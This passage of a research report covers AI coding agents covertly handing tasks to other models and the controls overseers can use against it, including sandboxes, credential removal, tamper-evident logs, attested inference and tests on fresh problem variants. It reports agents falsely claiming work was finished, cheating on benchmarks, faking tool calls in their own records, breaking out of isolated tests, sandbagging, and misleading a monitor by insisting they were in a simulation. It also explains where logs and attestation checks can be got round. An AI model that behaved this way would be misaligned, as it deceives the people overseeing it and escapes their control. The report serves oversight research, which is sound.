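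### Complaints from developers

In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) analysed 20,574 sessions from 1,639 projects in which software developers had used coding agents in their ordinary work. A language model searched the sessions for episodes in which the developer corrected or objected to what the agent had done. A second pass removed episodes that the conversation didn't support, leaving 16,118. Two experts checked 200 of these and judged 93% to be genuine.

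In 22.58% of the episodes, the agent misreported its own work, usually by saying that something was finished or working when it wasn't. For example, an agent would say that it had deployed a program successfully, and the next message would show that it hadn't. There were about 3,600 such episodes, so at most 18% of the sessions contained one, and probably fewer, because some sessions must have contained several.

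Tang and colleagues could count only the false reports that developers complained about in the conversation, so they missed any that developers believed or corrected without comment. Between February 2025 and April 2026, the overall rate of all the episodes they recorded fell, but misreporting made up a growing share of them. Agents may have improved at coding faster than at describing their work. Anthropic says that its newer Claude Mythos 5.1 is less likely than earlier models to claim falsely that it has completed a task.

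The analysis couldn't have revealed much covert delegation. None of its categories concerns who did the work, and the researchers merged subagents' output into the main agent's messages before looking for problems. A developer who received working code from an unauthorised helper would also have had little reason to complain.

### Solutions that agents ignored

Agents don't always use available help. In *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore*, Engländer, Althammer and colleagues (2026) planted complete solutions in three benchmarks. In SWE-Bench, which consists of bugs from real software projects, and Terminal-Bench, they put the solution in a file in the agent's working folder. In AppWorld, where agents do everyday tasks such as sending messages through simulated apps, they added a command documented as returning the complete solution to the task.

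The first percentage in each cell is the share of attempts in which the agent came across the solution. The second is the share in which it opened, ran or otherwise referred to the solution in a command.

| Benchmark | GPT-OSS-120B | GLM-4.7 | Command A Reasoning, trained on terminal tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench | 81.2%, 37.1% | 78.6%, 49.9% | 79.7%, 50.3% |
| SWE-Bench | 98.2%, 17.4% | 53.4%, 5.9% | 93.9%, 14.8% |
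| AppWorld | 97.5%, 0.5% | 100%, 0.3% | 90.8%, 6.3% |

The file names made little difference. On SWE-Bench, GPT-OSS-120B used the solution in only 7% of attempts when the file's name labeled it as the solution to this specific task and the file to read first.

Nobody had told the agents to work alone, so using the file wouldn't have broken a rule, and leaving it unused shouldn't be seen as honesty. Engländer and colleagues also had a language model read the agents' reasoning in the attempts where GPT-OSS-120B and GLM-4.7 saw the solution but didn't use it. The agents usually didn't mention the solution, or mentioned it and moved on. They said they preferred their own approach in at most 4.9% of these attempts on any benchmark, and never said they suspected a trap. When the researchers told GPT-OSS-120B to find the file and run it, it did so in 95% of attempts.

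The agents seem to have overlooked the solutions rather than resisted using them, and stronger agents may overlook fewer. GPT-OSS-120B's use of the planted file on Terminal-Bench rose from 11% of attempts to 37% with more reasoning. None of the three models is among today's best. An agent is also more likely to use a solution it finds while stuck and searching the internet for an answer than one it comes across while following a plan.

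In the experiment's SWE-Bench attempts, GPT-OSS-120B saw the name of the solution file nearly every time but opened or ran the file in fewer than one in five. An overseer who relied on logs and assumed that every agent that had come across a solution had borrowed it would mostly accuse agents that had solved the task themselves.

### Cases that nobody found

All the violations reported in *PostTrainBench* left evidence in the code or the record of the run, and several agents had described in comments what they were doing. An agent that downloaded a finished model, changed it slightly and deleted the script would have been much harder to catch. If a judge catches most agents that label their cheating but few that hide it, the known cases will look careless even if careful cheating is common. The number of flags therefore doesn't show how many agents hid their cheating successfully.

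The benchmarks also differ from ordinary use in ways that could push the rate of cheating up or down. In *PostTrainBench*, agents worked for hours towards a single score, with no user to consult and a better model available to download. Most people who use agents don't tempt them this strongly, but they also rarely have a judge reading every script. Agents may also behave better when they suspect a test, so Smyth and colleagues tried to make their tasks look like normal work. They say the measured rates are too low if agents overclaim more when they think nobody is watching.

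Few of the known cases involve a clear attempt to hide anything. Kimi K2.5 left a comment, and GPT-5.1 Codex Max may have forgotten the rule. In another *PostTrainBench* run, Gemini 3 Pro changed a setting to trick the evaluation script into using a different prompt format, then told the user about it in its final message. These agents might have confessed under questioning, but that is weak evidence of how an agent determined to keep its helper secret would respond.

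Some evidence points to more deliberate concealment. Smyth and colleagues cite an investigation by METR, which evaluates AI models, into an incident where OpenAI agents broke out of a test meant to isolate them. The agents expected the scorer to inspect the records of their actions. At least 96 of roughly 1,300 records contained clear signs of faked tool calls, so an overseer can't rely on records that an agent is able to falsify.

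## Preventing delegation through the agent's surroundings

Questioning starts once the solution exists, when the overseer can only infer where it came from. Architectural prevention acts earlier, by keeping the agent from reaching a helper, so it works even on an agent that could have defended borrowed work under questioning. An overseer can take several such measures, each of which depends on conditions that the overseer has to check.

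### Closing the network

The simplest measure is to run the agent's commands in a sandbox, a computing environment with no connection to the outside. One connection usually has to stay open because the agent's language model runs on separate servers, and the software that controls the agent has to send the model the text so far and receive its next step. The agent's own commands must not be able to use this connection. Otherwise, the agent could write a script that sends the nurses' scheduling task to a second copy of its model.

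If the sandbox stays closed throughout the task, neither an unprepared nor a studied borrower can get a solution, regardless of how well either would have understood it later. This assumes the sandbox contains no helper, such as a downloaded model or a solution left behind by an earlier run. The overseer also has to close the sandbox before revealing the task, because otherwise the agent could get a solution beforehand and bring it in with its notes.

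Many tasks require resources from outside the sandbox, such as a software library for scheduling problems. The overseer can permit a short list of addresses, but any of them may give the agent access to a helper. A code repository may contain a published solution, and many search engines now answer questions with a language model. Any site where the agent can post text and read replies could let it hold a whole conversation with a helper. Copying the necessary files into the sandbox in advance is safer, because the overseer can then search them for solutions.

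### Removing spare credentials and tools

Most commercial models require a key, a password for programs. An overseer can remove any key the agent doesn't need, along with tools that call other models, such as subagents and advisors. Tomašev and colleagues recommend giving an agent only the permissions its task requires, and granting access to sensitive services only while it needs them. They also suggest limiting which operations it can perform on each service.

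The last suggestion would have helped in *PostTrainBench*, where GPT-5.1 Codex Max used a key meant for grading to generate training data. The organisers could have kept the key themselves and given the agent a grading service that accepts an answer and returns only a score.

Removing keys does little if the network is open, because the agent could use a free chatbot that needs no key, or download an open model and run it locally. Removing them is most useful when some connection has to stay open and the overseer wants to limit what the agent can do with it.

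### Keeping complete records

A record of every call the agent makes can reveal delegation afterwards, though it doesn't prevent it. Software outside the agent's control has to keep the record, since METR found OpenAI agents that had faked tool calls in their own records. The record also has to cover every route out of the sandbox.

*Observability for Delegated Execution in Agentic AI Systems* (2026) proves that when agents are allowed to delegate, audit logs and traces of cause and effect cannot in general show which actions belonged to which delegated task. Several tasks may overlap, and each action can look properly authorised by itself. The paper proposes a gateway that intercepts each tool call as it happens and labels it with the delegated task it belongs to. The problem is easier when the agent has to work alone, because any call to another model is then a violation, whatever its purpose.

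Records of computing use can also expose copying. If the scheduling program is 9,000 tokens long and the agent's model generated only 3,000 tokens during the task, most of the text probably came from somewhere else. But the agent can defeat this check by retyping the program, and the check wouldn't catch a helper that supplied only a short piece of decisive advice.

Complete records also become very large. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) describes workflows with dozens of calls, several subagents and thousands of retrieved documents. It mentions keeping full records only for high-risk actions and summarizing the rest. This is reasonable for preventing damage, but a request for help with a program would probably count as low-risk, so the summary might leave it out.

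### Checking which model produced an output

An overseer who runs the agent's model can see directly what it generates. A customer who reaches the model through a company's servers can't, and has to trust the company or ask for evidence. Attested inference provides such evidence, either from the hardware or from a cryptographic proof. (Inference here means running a trained model to produce output.)

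The hardware version uses a protected area of a processor that the computer's owner can't read or alter. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) explains that the hardware signs a measurement of the software loaded at launch. Anyone can check the signature against the manufacturer's to confirm what is running.

This protection slows models only modestly. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) found that it reduced the throughput of a small Llama model on one H100 processor by 15% when the model handled one request at a time and by 3% when it handled 64. In *Confidential LLM Inference*, Chrapek, Copik and Mettaz (2025) measured losses of 4% to 8% on the same type of processor, which shrank as the workload grew.

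The customer now has to trust the chip maker instead of the company running the model. Song (2026) points out in *FlashProve-Next* that this includes trusting the maker's signing keys and firmware, and that the method doesn't cover Google's TPUs or Amazon's Trainium chips. According to *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), chip makers have also accepted weaker protection against physical attacks in exchange for speed, which matters if the company being checked has the machine in its own building.

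A cryptographic proof doesn't require trust in the hardware. The company publishes a commitment to its model's weights, a kind of fingerprint that doesn't reveal them, and then attaches to each reply a proof that those weights produced it. Anthropic released a prototype called FlashProve in November 2026 and tested it on a Llama model with 400 billion parameters. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) reports that a proof for 1,024 tokens is about 19 megabytes and takes 17 seconds to check. Producing the proofs used 72 to 94 times as much processor time as running the model normally. Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026) adds that the prototype can't handle more than 1,024 tokens of context, which is far too little for most agents.

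Solberg (2026) reports in *Sable*, which presents a competing system, that a FlashProve proof checks only one token by default. Sable proves a whole reply, including the random choices between possible next tokens. On a model with 32 billion parameters, the proof takes 41 to 50 times as long as computing the same tokens, and costs 6.4 cents for a request of 4,096 tokens. At that price, proving a million tokens would cost about $16, and more if the agent had a long history in its context. The company also has to serve a version of the model that uses only whole-number arithmetic. In 86.3% of cases, that version's top choice for the next token matched the original model's.

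If the overseer has the weights, running the model again takes much less computation. A model gives every possible next token a score, and the usual software adds random noise to the scores and picks the highest. The noise is generated from a number called a seed, so anyone with the same model, text and seed should get nearly the same tokens. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) found that over 98% of tokens matched exactly, and the rest differed because of small numerical differences between machines. With false alarms limited to 1%, its method could distinguish a model from a compressed version of itself almost perfectly (an AUC above 0.999) after 300 tokens.

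Text alone gives weaker evidence. Cai and colleagues trained classifiers to distinguish models from their compressed versions, and the classifiers did no better than guessing. A statistical comparison of outputs also failed when a company replaced only 20% of the outputs.

*API-TAIL* (2026) does better by measuring how surprising each reply would be if it came from the advertised model. Honest companies may run that model at different settings, which shifts the scores of all replies together, so the method corrects for that shift and counts the replies that still look odd. It wrongly flagged each of 26 honest services in at most 6.9% of simulated audits. When a company replaced 10% of replies, the method caught it at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 test settings, using 200 requests that cost under 16 cents. In one test setting, where the substitute was the previous version of the same model,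 it never caught the replacement, even with 400 requests.

Auditors can save money by checking only a random sample of replies. *IMMACULATE* (2026) calculates that if a company cheats on 10% of requests, and a check catches only 1% of the bad replies without ever flagging a good one, about 3,000 checks give a 95% chance of catching the company at least once. Sampling works against habitual cheating, but it will probably miss an agent that borrows a single important solution.

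### What attestation misses about delegation

Researchers designed these checks mainly to catch companies that replace an expensive model with a cheaper one. In covert delegation, however, the agent's own model may be the one running. If a helper's scheduling program arrives in the conversation and the agent's model copies it into its answer, every check passes because the model did generate those tokens from that input. The overseer therefore needs the complete input as well as the output.

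If the agent hides the helper's message and supplies an edited history, running the model again with the same seed should expose the edit, because the model would be very unlikely to write the same program without seeing the helper's version. Some other checks would miss it, such as comparing fingerprints of the model's internal activity while it reads a text. Karvonen and colleagues point out that a matching fingerprint shows only that the model could have processed the text, not that it wrote it.

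A second copy of the agent's model would also pass. Song states that a proof in his system shows that the company has a valid record of the computation, but doesn't show which machine did the work. His system checks only a random sample of the work, and with its default settings it would accept a reply in which just under half the tokens broke the sampling rule. A helper's decisive advice can be much shorter than half a reply. Lowering the limit on rule-breaking tokens to 10% makes the proof take about 6.6 times as much computation.

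Attestation is probably more useful during questioning, when it can show that the agent's model produced the answers. But a helper could still work out each answer and have the agent's model put it into words, as with the identity checks described earlier.

### Allowing delegation and tracing it

The overseer could also let the agent use helpers and require it to say which ones it used. Tomašev and colleagues describe a chain in which agent A gives a task to B, and B passes part of it to C. B checks C's work and sends A a signed report on it, along with B's own work. A then checks B's own work and whether B properly checked C's. B remains accountable for everything it hands in, including C's part.

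For the nurses' schedule, the agent would hand in the program with a signed statement that a stronger model wrote the search procedure. If the program then left a ward without nurses, the agent's operator would be accountable. For long chains of delegation, Tomašev and colleagues suggest fixed points where an agent must either accept full liability for everything further down the chain or stop and ask a human for new authority.

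Much of this doesn't exist yet. *AIP* (2026) notes that Tomašev and colleagues proposed tokens to carry permissions along a chain of delegation but supplied no working system, and that the two main protocols for connecting agents don't record delegation for audit. *AIP* offers its own implementation. In another proposal, *HDP* (2026), each agent adds a signed entry to a record that starts with the human who authorised the task. Anyone with the issuer's public key can check the entries.

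A signature shows who made a statement, but not whether the statement is true or complete. An agent that wants to hide its helper can leave out the helper's entry, and the rest of the chain will still look valid. Tracing therefore also needs a closed network, so that the agent can reach a helper only through the recorded route.

Allowing an agent to consult a stronger model openly also leaves it little reason to do so in secret, unless it wants the credit or a cheaper helper than the permitted one. This is probably better than a ban if the overseer only needs a good schedule, but it doesn't help an overseer who wants to measure what the agent can do alone.

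### When isolation fails

All of these measures depend on the setup working as intended. In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The instructions stated that there was no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left a connection open. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), an outside company ran the misconfigured environment. OpenAI had a different kind of failure in the month that Anthropic first reported its own. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) mentions OpenAI's disclosure that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment.

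None of these Anthropic models delegated its task to another system, but an agent with the same open connection could have done so while the overseer believed delegation was impossible and saw no need to question the agent.

Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three of the four incidents. The search missed a set of transcripts from tests that also had internet access. Staff came across this set, which contained the fourth incident, only while preparing material for METR, which is investigating the incidents independently. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had a model review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. The review found no further cases as serious as these four.

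Anthropic also tested whether its new monitors, which read a model's reasoning afterwards, would have caught the incidents. They would have missed the worst one because the model's repeated statements that it was in a simulation misled them. A monitor looking for delegation could make the same mistake if an agent's reasoning described a helper as an ordinary tool. It should therefore check the calls rather than rely on the agent's explanation of them.

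An overseer can reduce the risk by testing the isolation before each run. An ordinary program inside the sandbox can try to reach a range of outside addresses and report any that respond. This would catch a simple misconfiguration, but not a weakness that only a capable agent would find.

### Prevention and questioning compared

The table assumes that isolation works. "During the task" means from before the agent sees the task until it hands in the solution.

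| Threat | Questioning alone | Isolation during the task | Isolation during questioning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unprepared borrower | Likely to catch it | Prevents it | Stops it from getting help with the answers |
| Studied borrower | Mostly misses it | Prevents it | No effect |
| Helper that coaches the agent beforehand | Depends on questions the helper didn't foresee | Prevents the borrowing, but not coaching after the task | No effect |
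| Helper that answers during questioning | Mostly misses it | Prevents the borrowing, but not the live answers | Prevents it |
| Copy of the agent that passes on its full record | Can't catch it | Prevents it | No effect |
| Sandbagging | Unreliable | No effect | No effect |
| Solution memorised in training | Often misses it | No effect | No effect |

Isolating the agent during the task deals with studied borrowers and copies, the borrowers that questioning handles worst. It also doesn't depend on how well the agent explains itself, so a solver that explains its work badly isn't at risk of a false accusation. Records are more likely to lead to one, since agents in the experiment with planted solutions often saw the file without using it.

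To prevent coaching as well, the overseer has to keep the sandbox isolated from the start of the task until the end of the questioning. If the agent regains network access between handing in its program and answering questions, a helper can explain the program to it or suggest answers.

A closed sandbox doesn't give a sandbagging agent any reason to try to do well, and the agent can write a poor program there as easily as anywhere else. Isolation is still useful for keeping helpers out of the calibration interviews.

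Isolating the agent can't show that it understands its work either. The agent may have guessed, or it may have reproduced a published nurse-scheduling program that it memorized during training. Remembering a program isn't covert delegation, since the agent didn't get another system to do the task, but an overseer could easily mistake it for the ability to solve new scheduling problems. Changing the problem is a better test than asking about the program, because the published version may have come with a good explanation that the agent can repeat.

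### What prevention costs

The most obvious drawback is that agents lose useful tools. A programmer looking for a scheduling library would normally search the web, read the documentation and perhaps ask a colleague. An overseer who forbids delegation may get worse work, as happened in the tests by Smyth and colleagues. A score from a closed sandbox will also underestimate what the agent can do with its usual tools.

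Records also take time to read. Anthropic needed a model to review 9.2 million transcripts, and that model could make mistakes too. Complete records can also contain private data. In a hospital, for instance, every call the scheduling agent makes might include the nurses' names and sick leave.

Outsiders may not be able to inspect the setup. A hospital that buys the program from a software company can question the company's agent, but it can't see what the agent had access to. Questioning has an advantage here because it needs only a conversation. An inspection can require much more access. For its investigation of the Anthropic incidents, METR signed an agreement with Anthropic that gives it wide access to transcripts and staff for an initial eight weeks.

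*Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) argues that when two organisations whose agents worked together are in dispute, a neutral third party should be able to check the record without trusting either side. It proposes records that reveal any later tampering. This protects existing entries, but a company could still send a request to a helper through an unrecorded route.

Hardware attestation could let the hospital check the network rules as well as the model. If the software that controls the sandbox runs in the protected area, its signed measurement could cover both. Cai and colleagues note that outsiders can interpret such a measurement only if the software is open and they can verify the model's fingerprint. The measurement also would not reveal a misconfiguration in equipment outside the protected area.

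### Solving a fresh variant in a sealed environment

An overseer can combine isolation with a test of ability. The agent does the original task with its usual tools, and the overseer then makes it solve a new version of the problem in a closed sandbox:

1. The agent hands in the original program, so it can't change it later.
2. The overseer picks a variant of similar difficulty that the agent couldn't have predicted, such as a schedule for two hospitals that share nurses.
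3. The overseer tests the sandbox's isolation, then starts a fresh copy of the agent inside, without its notes or the original program.
4. The copy writes a program for the variant, and a computer grades it on hidden tests. The overseer repeats this with other copies and variants.
5. With the sandbox still closed, an examiner questions the agent about both programs.

Without the removal of the notes and the original program, an agent that has studied a helper's solution could adapt it. An overseer who only wants to know whether the agent can maintain the program should leave both in place. For students, the nearest equivalent to removing these materials is Engelhardt's weekly quizzes in a locked-down browser.

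How much the overseer can learn about the original program from the results depends on how often the agent succeeds. Suppose the original works, and the overseer initially thinks there is a 10% chance that the agent borrowed it from a helper whose programs work 90% of the time. If the agent solves only one variant in 20, the original was about 18 times as likely to work if a helper wrote it as if the agent did (0.90/0.05), and the chance of borrowing rises to 67%. If the agent solves 16 in 20, the ratio is 0.90/0.80, and the chance rises to just 11%.

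Twenty attempts also leave a lot of uncertainty. An agent that solved one of them could have a true success rate of up to about 25%, which would put the chance of borrowing at 29%. The calculation also assumes that the variants are as hard as the original. If they are harder, the overseer will suspect too many solvers.

Failure in the sandbox can be fairly strong evidence of borrowing, but success is only weak evidence of where the original solution came from. Success means the agent could have done the work, which is enough for an overseer who wants to measure ability. If it matters who did the work, for example because the agent had a limit on computing time, the overseer has to run the original task in isolation.

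This design relies less on explanations than questioning alone does. GPT-5.4 solved puzzles but then failed to answer related questions, and an agent like that would get credit here for a working program. A helper can't supply the answers live, and coaching on the original program doesn't help a fresh copy that starts without notes. Unlike isolation alone, the design lets the agent use its normal tools for the real task, and the variants make it harder to pass with a program memorised in training.

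The questions about the variant also serve as a calibration interview, since the overseer knows that the agent wrote that program itself. It would be suspicious if the agent explained the variant well and then explained the original poorly, provided that it had a similar record of its work on both.

Sandbagging remains a problem because an agent that would rather seem weak can deliberately fail every variant, leading the overseer to conclude that a helper produced the original solution. Training a copy of the agent on a few correct solutions before the test might reveal the agent's real ability, as it did in the auditing game.

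Nobody seems to have published a test of this combined design. It would be slow, because each variant could take the agent as long as the original task. An overseer could therefore use it on a random sample of tasks, which would be effective against an agent that borrows often, and have the agent do the most important tasks in a closed sandbox from the start.
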